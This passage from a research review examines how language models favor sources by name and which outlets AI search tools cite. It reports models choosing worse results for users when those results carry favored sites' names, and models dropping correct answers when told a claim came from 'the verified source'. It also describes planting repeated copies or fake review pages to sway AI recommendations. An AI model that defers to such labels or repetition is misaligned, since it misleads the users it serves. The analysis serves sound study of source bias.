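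### News outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, on 12 models from six companies. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most are small. In the direct test, a model saw only the names of two sources and ranked them. In the indirect test, it chose between two items, each labeled with a source's name. The items were news stories or research papers with the same content in different words, or identical products. The sources included 60 news outlets from the left, center and right, 50 journals and conferences, and 70 online shops.

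For each source, the researchers calculated the share of comparisons it won. A model with no preferences would give every source about 50%. A model that always chose the higher-ranked outlet from a fixed ranking would produce shares from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. GPT-4.1-Mini's standard deviation for the 60 outlets was 29 points when it saw only names, so its choices followed an almost fixed ranking. The standard deviation fell to 18 points when it had stories to read.

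Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. This is clearest for Llama, whose 8-billion-parameter model scored 19 in the indirect news test, while the 1-billion model scored 11. But in the same test, GPT-4.1-Nano had slightly stronger preferences than the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model had stronger preferences than its 12-billion model. Later training also matters. DeepSeek's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored only 4, despite starting from the same base model as Meta's.

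Models with strong preferences ranked the sources in similar orders, even when the models came from different companies. This directly supports the worry about correlated judges. Like Yang and Menczer, the researchers suspect that shared training text is the cause.

The direct and indirect rankings often differed. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favor accounts with fewer followers when asked to rank them by follower count alone, but it gave more weight to high counts when choosing between stories. The credibility scores a model gives when asked may therefore not reliably predict which sources it will cite.

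Some of the preferences varied sensibly with the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on a health paper and 19% when it was on a computer vision paper. Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other results were odd, such as *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranking above a machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

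Models used context less sensibly in another benchmark, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), which measured how often they hallucinated, or stated something false, when claims came with citations. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated 36% of the time with citations from other fields and 7% with legal ones, although a citation from an unrelated field should influence a model less. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the citation's field made almost no difference.

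Models also don't always recognize the same source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the full name, but in only 53% when shown the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that models could also mistake an impostor for a trusted source if the impostor chose a similar-looking name.

### Real articles with swapped names

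Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, which publishes left, center and right-leaning articles on the same event side by side. A model had to pick one article to publish. The researchers ran this under six conditions: with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, with the names shown and an instruction not to be biased, and with the names swapped between articles in three different ways.

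Models chose right-leaning articles less often than the others even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. When the researchers put the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on right-leaning articles, the models often chose those articles. Much of the models' apparent bias against conservative arguments is therefore a bias against conservative outlets. The smallest models had weak preferences and chose similarly whatever the label. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the citations that language models generate, and their title states their conclusion: *Media Source Matters More Than Content*.

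The origin of these preferences is still unclear. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few of them and ranked high. These counts don't separate praise from complaints, so what people write about an outlet may still explain its rank.

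### Invented sources and repeated claims

Real outlets have reputations, which makes it hard to tell whether a model favors newspapers in general or *The New York Times* in particular. So in *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts. They showed 13 openly available models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was right. The researchers then measured how much adding a source to each table changed the probability of each answer.

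All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the models taken together ranked government agencies first. Preferring government agencies is a sensible default for a date of birth, which a civil registry would have on file, but it would be a poor one for a dispute about the registry's own mistakes, which the experiment didn't include.

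Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when it had to choose between facts.

The order of preference turned out to be easy to reverse. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim that appeared in three different ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
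|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30 points |
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 34 points |
| One copy of the table, naming both users | 6 points |

With two copies, every model came to favor the social media claim. The models responded mainly to the extra copy rather than the extra user, the same mistake made by the judge who counted a reprinted article as another source. A search tool that retrieves the same false story from several pages could make this mistake even if no one has tampered with the model.

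An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. In a test of a government source against an unattributed claim, this training and an instruction about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

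The fix worked on kinds of sources that were absent from the training examples, but Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one model. The fix also preserves whatever preferences the original model had, including any that were wrong.

### Where in the network a preference forms

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked inside models that read images. They made screenshots of news articles on neutral subjects, such as a reservoir repair, and put the name of one of eight real outlets at the top of each. They asked each model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared its scores for "yes" and "no". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, the scores correspond to a 99.8% chance of "yes" for *The New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*.

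The reputable outlets had a broadsheet layout and the others a tabloid one, so the layout may explain a little of that difference. But the *Daily Mail*, which had the same tabloid layout as the *Enquirer*, got 81%. The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though with only eight outlets the true value could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. In one clear disagreement, the model ranked the *Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it lower.

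The researchers also wrote two versions of each article, one well-sourced and one with anonymous sources and sensational wording. On average, the answer was still "yes" for reputable outlets with the sensational version and "no" for the others with the well-sourced one. By the researchers' measure, the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the evidence. The outlet outweighed the evidence in five of seven models, while an author's byline did so in none.

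Liao and Cao call this deference to the outlet over the evidence. But their question asks about the news source, so a person would also be right to answer it mainly from the name. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet, so it could evidently read the evidence when the question called for it.

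To find where the judgment forms, the researchers used activation patching. A model passes its input through layers, each of which revises the numbers that represent the text. The researchers ran the model on the same article twice, once under the *Mail*'s name and once under the *Enquirer*'s. They then copied the numbers at one layer, at the position where the model produces its answer, from the *Mail* run into the *Enquirer* run, and repeated this for each layer.

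Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. At layer 19 of 28 it began to move the *Enquirer*'s score toward the *Mail*'s, and in the last layers it moved the score all the way. A model from another family showed the same change at the same relative depth. At this depth, the judgment reaches the position that produces the answer. The model may store what it has learned about the *Mail* earlier, at the position of the name, which the experiment did not change.

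Differences in evidence passed through the same layers as efficiently as differences in outlet, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate channel for reputation that a developer could switch off. When the researchers adjusted the numbers at one layer, the outlet's influence fell by 41% and the model kept three-quarters of its sensitivity to evidence. But the adjustment affects all outlets at once, so it couldn't correct the *Mail*'s rating alone.

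Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a form of deference that is harder to defend. They gave eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". All the models except Gemini-3.1-Pro, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. The note didn't identify the source or who had verified it, so the models had no track record to rely on.

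In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. In three openly available models, the researchers could remove much of the deference to sources while leaving most of the deference to users in place, and they could also do the reverse. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users may therefore leave it just as likely to defer to a web page whose author calls it verified.

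### Newer models in live searches

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic experiment. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, searched the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers could then compare results from different websites that met the same requirements.

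Every model favored some websites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. All 12 favored Walmart. Ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. For 10 of the 12 most common websites, no model favored the site while another avoided it.

Song and colleagues then took pairs of results that met the same requirements, one from a site the model favored and one from a site it avoided, and swapped the sites' names. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 points more often when it carried the favored site's name. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for papers. Across the 12 models, the difference for products ranged from 19 to 65 points.

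These preferences can lead the model to choose a worse result for the user. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. It chose the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a favored site and the better one came from a site it avoided, but 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. The names may not explain the whole difference, because the results could also differ in ways the requirements didn't cover. Hiding the names and web addresses weakened the preferences, narrowing the gap between favored and avoided sites by about 12 points.

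The study also shows one way such a preference can arise. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of comparisons between equally good products. When it had the better product in half of the examples, they chose it about half the time. The models had learned a real pattern in the training examples, but they kept applying it to comparisons where it didn't help.

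Song and colleagues warn that such a preference could grow if a model's choices become training data for later models. The result would be an entrenched bias that began as an accurate observation.

None of these experiments included the strongest current models, so it is hard to say whether those models have the same preferences. The evidence on the trend is mixed. In Song and colleagues' data, newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones, but Gemini-3.1-Pro didn't follow the "verified source" at all.

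None of the experiments included people using a search tool for their own purposes. A real user might name a preferred newspaper, open several links or ignore the recommendation. Commercial tools also have their own search software and instructions, and they can cite several sources, so a website that loses a forced choice might still appear in the answer. A shop therefore can't work out from the 27-point difference for GPT-5.6-Luna how many customers it would lose.

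### Telling a model to ignore the name

Instructing the model to disregard the source had little effect in most of these experiments. Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for. Khan and colleagues tested this by having models choose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to decide by price. When told to decide by delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

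| Study | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Don't be swayed by preconceptions about news sources | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference for left-leaning and centrist articles |
| Song and colleagues | The web address has no relation to the product's price | Choice of the favored shop changed by between −1.1 and +1.3 points |
| Song and colleagues | The less favored shop is usually cheap | Choice of the favored shop fell by 7 to 23 points |
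| Liao and Cao | Judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet | The outlet's influence fell by 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | Choose a seller by price | Choice of the cheapest seller rose by 21.6 points |

Ignoring a newspaper's name is harder for a model than choosing by price. The model can compare prices directly, but to ignore the name it has to work out how it would have judged the article without it, which people also find difficult. The 89% reduction is not a clear exception, because Liao and Cao had originally asked whether the source was credible, and telling the model to ignore the outlet changed that into a question about the article.

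Telling the model that the less favored shop is cheap does work, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false. It also requires knowing beforehand which shop the model underrates.

### Good use of evidence, or prejudice

A publisher's name is good evidence to the extent that the publisher's record on a subject predicts whether its next claim on that subject is true. Experiments that swap names can't measure this because they don't check the record. Suppose a model gives the newspaper in the outage example a likelihood ratio of 9 and the magazine a ratio of 3. The model will favor the newspaper's label in every trial, whether the newspaper's record supports a ratio of 9 or only 3, the same as the magazine's.

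Some of the preferences probably have a basis. Song and colleagues found that websites whose results met users' requirements more often tended to get higher preference scores. A well-informed reader would also trust a medical journal more on medicine than on computer vision.

A name should matter less as better evidence becomes available. When a product's page gave no price, models sometimes justified choosing a favored shop by saying it is usually cheap, which is a fair guess when the price is unknown. After Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, all five models they tested chose the favored shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94% of the time. Delivery or returns might justify some of that preference, but a reputation for low prices could not, since the prices were the same.

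Schuster and colleagues add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people in marginalized groups are sometimes more credible than an official account. A model that always ranks agencies above individuals would get those cases wrong, even if the rule worked well on average.

The clearest case of prejudice comes from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). The researchers had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, then had each model rate its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, sometimes of a particular nationality, or to an AI model. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statements.

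All four models agreed less with statements when the author was described as "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one example, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as an American.

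Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as sharing their government's position and rate a statement lower when it departs from that position. The statements were opinions, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat a Chinese newspaper's factual reporting. But an author's nationality has no bearing on whether an argument for public healthcare is sound. And a person who disagrees with their own government may be taking a risk by saying so, which isn't a good reason to believe them less.

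## Which sources deployed AI search tools cite

Audits of AI search tools record which websites appear in the answers people get. The selection depends on the search software, what publishers allow, and what AI companies have paid for, as well as which source names the model prefers. Most of these audits examine whether a few sources receive most of the citations.

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. If four outlets receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a tool's citations, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If ten outlets receive 10% each, it is 0.10. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same HHI. That number is about 3.3 in the first case and 10 in the second. Competition regulators use a scale that runs to 10,000, on which 0.30 becomes 3,000.

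Other studies use the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally citations are divided among the sites that receive any. It runs from 0, when every cited site gets the same number, to nearly 1. It can differ greatly from the HHI. A tool that cites only two outlets, equally often, has a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 0.50.

### Citations to news outlets

Yang analyzed real conversations from March to May 2025 and found that only 9% of citations went to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. They gave 67.3% to their 20 most-cited outlets, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

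The shares Yang lists imply an HHI of about 0.08 for OpenAI and about 0.01 for each of the other two companies. Perplexity looks much closer to OpenAI on the Gini coefficient (0.77 versus 0.83). Its models cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, and rarely cited outlets raise the Gini while barely affecting the HHI.

People also get most of their news from a few outlets without AI, so these figures need a comparison. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares AI tools' citations with estimated visits to the same outlets in 76 countries. Grok's citations were more concentrated than visits in 67% of the countries, and Gemini's were in 86%. ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) fell in between. In the median country, the HHI of Grok's citations was 1.23 times that of visits, and Gemini's was 2.08 times.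 A smaller dataset, which added Perplexity and an OpenAI model, showed the same pattern. When Carragher grouped outlets by owner, the difference shrank but remained.

Some of this difference may come from counting too few citations. Suppose a tool picks among ten outlets at random, with equal probability, each time it cites one. After thousands of citations its HHI will be close to 0.10, but after ten it will average 0.19, because some outlets will have been picked more than once and others not at all. Carragher acknowledges that tools cite few sources by design, which may make some extra concentration unavoidable. This sampling effect would be largest in countries whose outlets the tools seldom cite.

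The tools also agreed with one another more than the outlets' popularity would explain. The correlation between two tools' rankings of a country's outlets was 0.65, but it would have been about 0.26 if the tools were alike only because both tend to cite outlets with many visitors. The tools may rate the outlets' quality similarly. But most of the questions were in English, so every tool may have favored outlets that publish in English, regardless of how many people read them locally.

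Carragher estimates that if all search traffic passed through AI Overviews and followed their citations, the concentration of US news ownership would rise by 33.3%. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026, raises that concentration by 9.9%. The 33.3% figure is hypothetical, since people click only about one AI citation in twenty and may keep visiting their usual sites.

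### One hundred questions about UK news

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four tools in October and November 2025. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT cited *The Guardian* in 58% of its answers, *The Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, gives each tool's leading outlet as a share of its links to news publishers:

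| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of news links | HHI from that outlet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 0.17 |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | 0.07 |

An outlet such as *The Guardian* can appear in 58% of answers but receive only 27% of the links, because most answers link to several outlets. The share of answers is better for estimating how many users see the outlet, and the share of links is better for calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration.

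In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen calculated the full HHI for each tool from its ten most-cited news brands and compared the results with 2017 figures for how people in the UK reached online news. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, which were themselves more concentrated than visits through search or social media. Nielsen cautions that most of the 2017 data came from tracking real users, whereas the AI data came from prompting the tools. An AI model generated IPPR's questions, and real users might ask about a wider range of subjects.

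AI Overviews look less unusual when compared with more recent data on news site visits. Carragher estimates that the BBC receives 40% of visits to UK news sites whose owners are known, almost the same as its 41% share of news links in AI Overviews. Gemini and ChatGPT differ much more from what British people read, since neither cited the BBC.

### Citations to all websites

Studies that count every kind of website find much less concentration. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries on six AI tools and on Google and Bing. The AI tools' Gini coefficients ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Google and 0.89 for Bing. They found that 37% of the websites appeared only in the AI tools' answers.

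The Gini result is weaker than it looks because the only tools that differed significantly from both search engines, Gemini and Grok, also cited the fewest sources. Gemini gave no links in 38% of its answers and Grok gave none in 82%. A tool that makes few citations will tend to cite most of its sources only once, which lowers the Gini even if the tool favors some sources heavily.

The 37% figure counts a website cited once the same as one cited a thousand times. The researchers also collected only the first page of ordinary results, so some of the "missing" sites may have been on the second. Ordinary search engines also differ greatly from one another. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Google's results had even less in common with Bing's than with those of Google's own AI tools.

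Grossman and colleagues also found that Google's AI tools relied less on popular websites than its ordinary search did. The top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for the first source in Gemini. However, both AI tools cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often than ordinary search did.

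Not every study has found that AI tools favor little-known sites. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) reports that Aral, Li and Zuo found fewer such sites in AI Overviews than in ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues used a different set of queries, including thousands about shopping and local services, which may explain why their results differ.

### Why the studies disagree

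Most of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Result for AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher | Citations to each country's news outlets | Visits to those outlets | More concentrated in 67% to 86% of countries |
| Nielsen | Links to UK news brands | Ways of reaching UK news in 2017 | Far more concentrated |
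| Zhou and colleagues | Visits sent to news and media sites | Visits sent by ordinary search | About 3 to 8 times as concentrated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Citations to all websites | First page of Google and Bing | Slightly less concentrated |
| Grossman and colleagues | Citations to all websites | First page of Google | Fewer very popular websites |

A tool's news citations can be highly concentrated even when its citations overall are not. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 citations, of which 90 go to news outlets. One news agency gets 45 of those and 45 newspapers get one each, while the other 910 citations go to 910 different websites. The HHI is about 0.26 for news but only 0.003 for all websites. The news figure is the relevant one for concerns about political news.

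A tool can also cite a wide range of websites overall but show each person only a few of them. The AI answers that Zhang and colleagues collected had 4.3 links on average, and a page of ordinary results had 10.3. Grossman and colleagues found no such gap. The AI tools in their study gave between nine and ten sources and ordinary search gave about nine, but they left out queries for which any of the three gave no sources.

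The third row of the table covers visits, which depend on what users clicked as well as what the tools cited. Zhou and colleagues estimated the visits that five AI tools sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. The HHI ranged from 0.017 for Grok to 0.048 for Perplexity, compared with 0.006 for ordinary search. These values are much lower than the UK ones because the BBC has a far larger share of UK news than of world news. HHIs are comparable only when they cover the same set of outlets.

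Together, the studies support the claim that AI tools concentrate attention on fewer news outlets than audiences or ordinary search do, but they don't support the same claim about websites in general.

### Political leaning

In Yang's data, 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations went to left-leaning outlets, depending on the company, and 0.3% to 1.2% went to right-leaning ones. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets. Yang measured an outlet's leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its stories on Twitter. The imbalance remained after Yang adjusted for the question's subject and the user's country.

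Ordinary search also leans left. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Zhang and colleagues found averages of −0.53 for Google, −1.18 for Bing, and between −0.63 and −1.25 for the six AI tools. Zhou and colleagues, who weighted sites by visits, put ordinary search at −0.43, four of the five AI tools within 0.05 of that, and the fifth, Claude, at −0.72. They report that Aral and colleagues found more right-leaning and centrist sources in AI Overviews than in ordinary search.

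AI tools cite left-leaning news more than right-leaning news, but there is little evidence that this imbalance is much larger than that of the search engines they may replace. The model probably contributes to it, since models in label-swap experiments chose right-leaning articles less often when the outlets' names were shown. Deciding whether the imbalance is unfair would require comparing equally accurate outlets, as with Wikipedia's citations.

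The language of a question can affect which sources are cited more than the choice of tool does. Carragher found that state-controlled media received 16.7% of citations to each country's own outlets when users asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Answers to questions in Russian cited Russian state media 5.3 times as often as answers to questions in English did.

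People who write in Russian may ask about different things, and there may be few independent Russian-language outlets left to cite. The pattern is also uncertain beyond those two countries. In seven of the ten countries with enough data, the tools cited state-controlled outlets more than the outlets' traffic would predict, and in the other three they cited them less, a split that could easily be due to chance.

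### Source quality and what users prefer

Most of the news that AI tools cite comes from outlets rated high-quality. Yang found that these outlets received 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. The ratings combine NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and other lists, and apply to outlets rather than to the cited articles.

Comparisons with ordinary search are less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that Bing had the highest average credibility, but 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which has a good rating. Wikipedia lowered every tool's average because it made up about a third of all rated results and Media Bias/Fact Check scores it slightly below the middle of the scale. These averages therefore depend more on how one rater scores two websites than on how well a tool chooses its sources.

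Grossman and colleagues used a narrower test, asking what each member of the US Congress and each runner-up in the last election was known for. About half of the sources had credibility ratings. Among those, 10.6% of the ordinary search results had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. Gemini's figure is somewhat concerning, but the gap between AI Overviews and ordinary search is very small.

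Users don't seem to reward better sources. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which a person chose between two answers that both cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets significantly affected the choice, but longer answers tended to win. Nine in ten citations went to high-quality outlets, so users had little bad sourcing to notice, and a tool that cited terrible outlets might still lose users. But training a tool on such choices will make its answers longer before it improves their evidence.

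### When a publisher blocks the tool

An outlet may be missing because it excluded itself. The BBC, for example, was the leading news source in Google's AI Overviews but absent from Google's Gemini. Publishers can opt out of Gemini through a setting called Google-Extended, but at the time of the IPPR study they couldn't leave AI Overviews without harming their visibility in ordinary search. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT, saying in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that it respects the choice of publishers who don't want their content in its answers.

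Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including *The New York Times*, CNN and Reuters, that Gemini never cited, although each appeared in ordinary search results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries. All of them had opted out through Google-Extended, so the missing citations are not evidence that Gemini rated them unreliable.

Publishers who opted out also appeared less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even after the researchers controlled for a site's popularity and subject. Google says the setting has no effect on AI Overviews. Sites that opt out may differ in some other way, such as having a paywall, so the study can't show whether the setting is responsible.

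Blocking a crawler doesn't always prevent citation. The BBC received 31% of Perplexity's news links even though its robots.txt file disallows Perplexity's crawler. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such files. According to Tobitt, Perplexity says it respects the files and has changed its agreements with outside companies that collect pages for it.

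Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of blocking by comparing sites that began to block Perplexity with sites that hadn't, before and after each block. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. After blocking, sites received 46% to 48% fewer visits from Perplexity than they otherwise would have. This fits the BBC's experience that a block reduces access but doesn't end it.

They then tried to separate the supply of sources from Perplexity's selection among them. For each month, they calculated an HHI for the sites that still allowed Perplexity, weighting each site by its 2022 search traffic. Because those weights are fixed, this index changes only when publishers block or readmit Perplexity. It rose only a little, while the HHI of the visits Perplexity sent more than doubled, from about 0.026 to 0.059 by the end of 2025. Blocking therefore explains little of the increase,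 and the rest must come from how Perplexity selects sources or which links its users click.

Publishers with high ratings for factual reporting made up between 85% and 97% of those that blocked each tool, so the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average. The tools' selection of sources seems to have partly offset this drop, since all five sent visitors to better-rated sites than ordinary search did. On a scale from 0 (the best factual rating) to 10 (the worst), the tools averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, and ordinary search averaged 2.50.

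Zhou and colleagues also conclude that when large publishers block Perplexity, other large publishers gain most of the lost visits. They estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in blocking among sites of similar size increases visits to a site that doesn't block Perplexity by about 52%. That seems too large to be displaced traffic alone. If sites that receive a tenth of the group's visits block Perplexity and lose about half of those visits, the other sites can gain only about 5% of the group's visits. Perplexity may have been sending more people to large sites for other reasons during the months when large sites were starting to block it.

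### Reporting without a citation

Publishers can't keep their reporting out of an AI search tool's answers just by blocking the tool, because other sites repeat the story. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models with web search about 140 recent articles from Canadian outlets. The answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time when the article was behind a paywall and 70% when it was free. In most of the paywalled cases, the models had probably found a free version elsewhere, although some cited the paywalled page directly.

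About half of the answers (52%) linked to a Canadian news site, but the models named the outlet that had published the original article in only 1% to 16% of answers. That share rose to between 74% and 97% when the question named the outlet and asked for sources, so the models can credit the original outlet but usually don't unless asked.

Counting links can understate concentration. If one newspaper breaks a story and five websites rewrite it, a tool that cites all five looks diverse, but its whole answer depends on the newspaper's reporting.

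### Licensing deals

OpenAI pays *The Guardian* to use short summaries and extracts of its journalism in ChatGPT, and *The Guardian* was the outlet ChatGPT cited most in the IPPR study. IPPR worries that such deals could shut out small and local publishers, who are less likely to get one. In *AI's got news for you*, IPPR accuses AI companies of making "invisible editorial choices" about what the public sees.

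The deal is a plausible reason for *The Guardian*'s lead in ChatGPT, but Gemini gave the paper an even larger share of its news links (37%, compared with 27% in ChatGPT). The BBC, *The Guardian*'s largest free competitor, was missing from both tools. *The Guardian* might have come first in ChatGPT without any payment.

A licence may affect citations only by giving the tool access to articles it couldn't otherwise use, or the company may also rank licensed publishers' articles higher. To detect preferential ranking, researchers could follow a publisher whose articles were already open to a tool before it signed a deal. If the publisher's share of citations then rose in that tool but not in rival tools answering the same questions, that would suggest the company was favouring its partners. The IPPR study covered only one point in time, so it can't provide this comparison.

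### Sources that AI wrote

AI tools can cite a growing amount of text written by other AI systems. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 cited pages, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

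The overall figure is probably too low. In the researchers' tests, Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

AI-generated text can be accurate. Some of the pages were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles, and scientists may have used chatbots to improve the English of sound papers. Others look worse, including 28 AI-generated pages the tools cited from factually.co, whose homepage includes the line "Accuracy is hard" about the site's own work. The audit didn't check whether the pages were accurate, or how many AI-generated pages ordinary search would have returned for the same questions.

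These pages came from 1,754 sites, and about two-thirds of those sites had only one such page in the collection, so excluding a few bad sites would leave most of the pages in place. A site-wide rating would be a poor guide in these cases, because the same site may publish both a reporter's work and text written by a chatbot.

Grokipedia is an exception, since Grok writes all of it. In the test on members of Congress, Gemini relied on Grokipedia more than ordinary Google search did, although Wikipedia's editors class Grokipedia as deprecated. Grossman and colleagues don't show that the cited articles were wrong. But because language models make some of the same errors, an article by Grok only weakly confirms what Gemini writes.

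A poor source can mislead a tool even if it isn't AI-generated. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, someone searched Google for the winner and got an AI Overview stating that Paul had won. It listed several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. The other links made the answer look better supported than it was.

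### Pages written for AI tools to find

Some publishers write pages mainly so that AI tools will cite them, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. For example, a company might publish a list of the best products in its category and rank its own first. *Synthetic Sources?* warns that propagandists could do the same on a larger scale by filling the web with AI-generated articles. In the example of someone choosing an internet provider, a small network of fake review sites could be enough to change the AI tool's recommendation, especially since extra copies of a claim can outweigh a better source.

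Researchers disagree about how well tailoring pages to AI search tools works. Grossman and colleagues are skeptical because AI Overviews and Gemini had only about 11% of their sources in common, so a page tailored to one tool may never appear in the other. AI Overviews also returned noticeably different sources when the same search was run twice. This unpredictability is a bigger problem for a company promoting a single page than for a propagandist with thousands of pages, who needs only a few to appear.

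It is harder to establish how common such pages are among the sources that tools cite. Pangram can indicate that a machine wrote a page, but not whether the owner wanted to influence chatbots, attract advertising or save on writers. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of manipulation, especially since people can also write pages for AI tools to find.

Some of these citations may result from what researchers call data voids, which are obscure subjects with no reliable page to cite. A tool that has to answer a question on such a subject will use whatever exists. If data voids are the main cause, planted pages should appear mostly in answers to questions that few reputable sites have covered. If planted pages also displace good sources on well-covered subjects, the tools are selecting sources badly, and publishing more good pages wouldn't fix that.

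## Ways to let people challenge and correct source rankings

A regional newspaper that never appears in an AI tool's answers can't easily find out why. The tool may rate it as unreliable, the search may have missed its pages, or a larger site may have rewritten its story. The most direct remedy is for the tool's operator to publish its rating of each source, with the evidence and a way to appeal. Tobitt reports that the think tank IPPR wants something similar, standardized "nutrition labels" on AI news that show users how the tool selects its sources.

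### A record that an outlet can challenge

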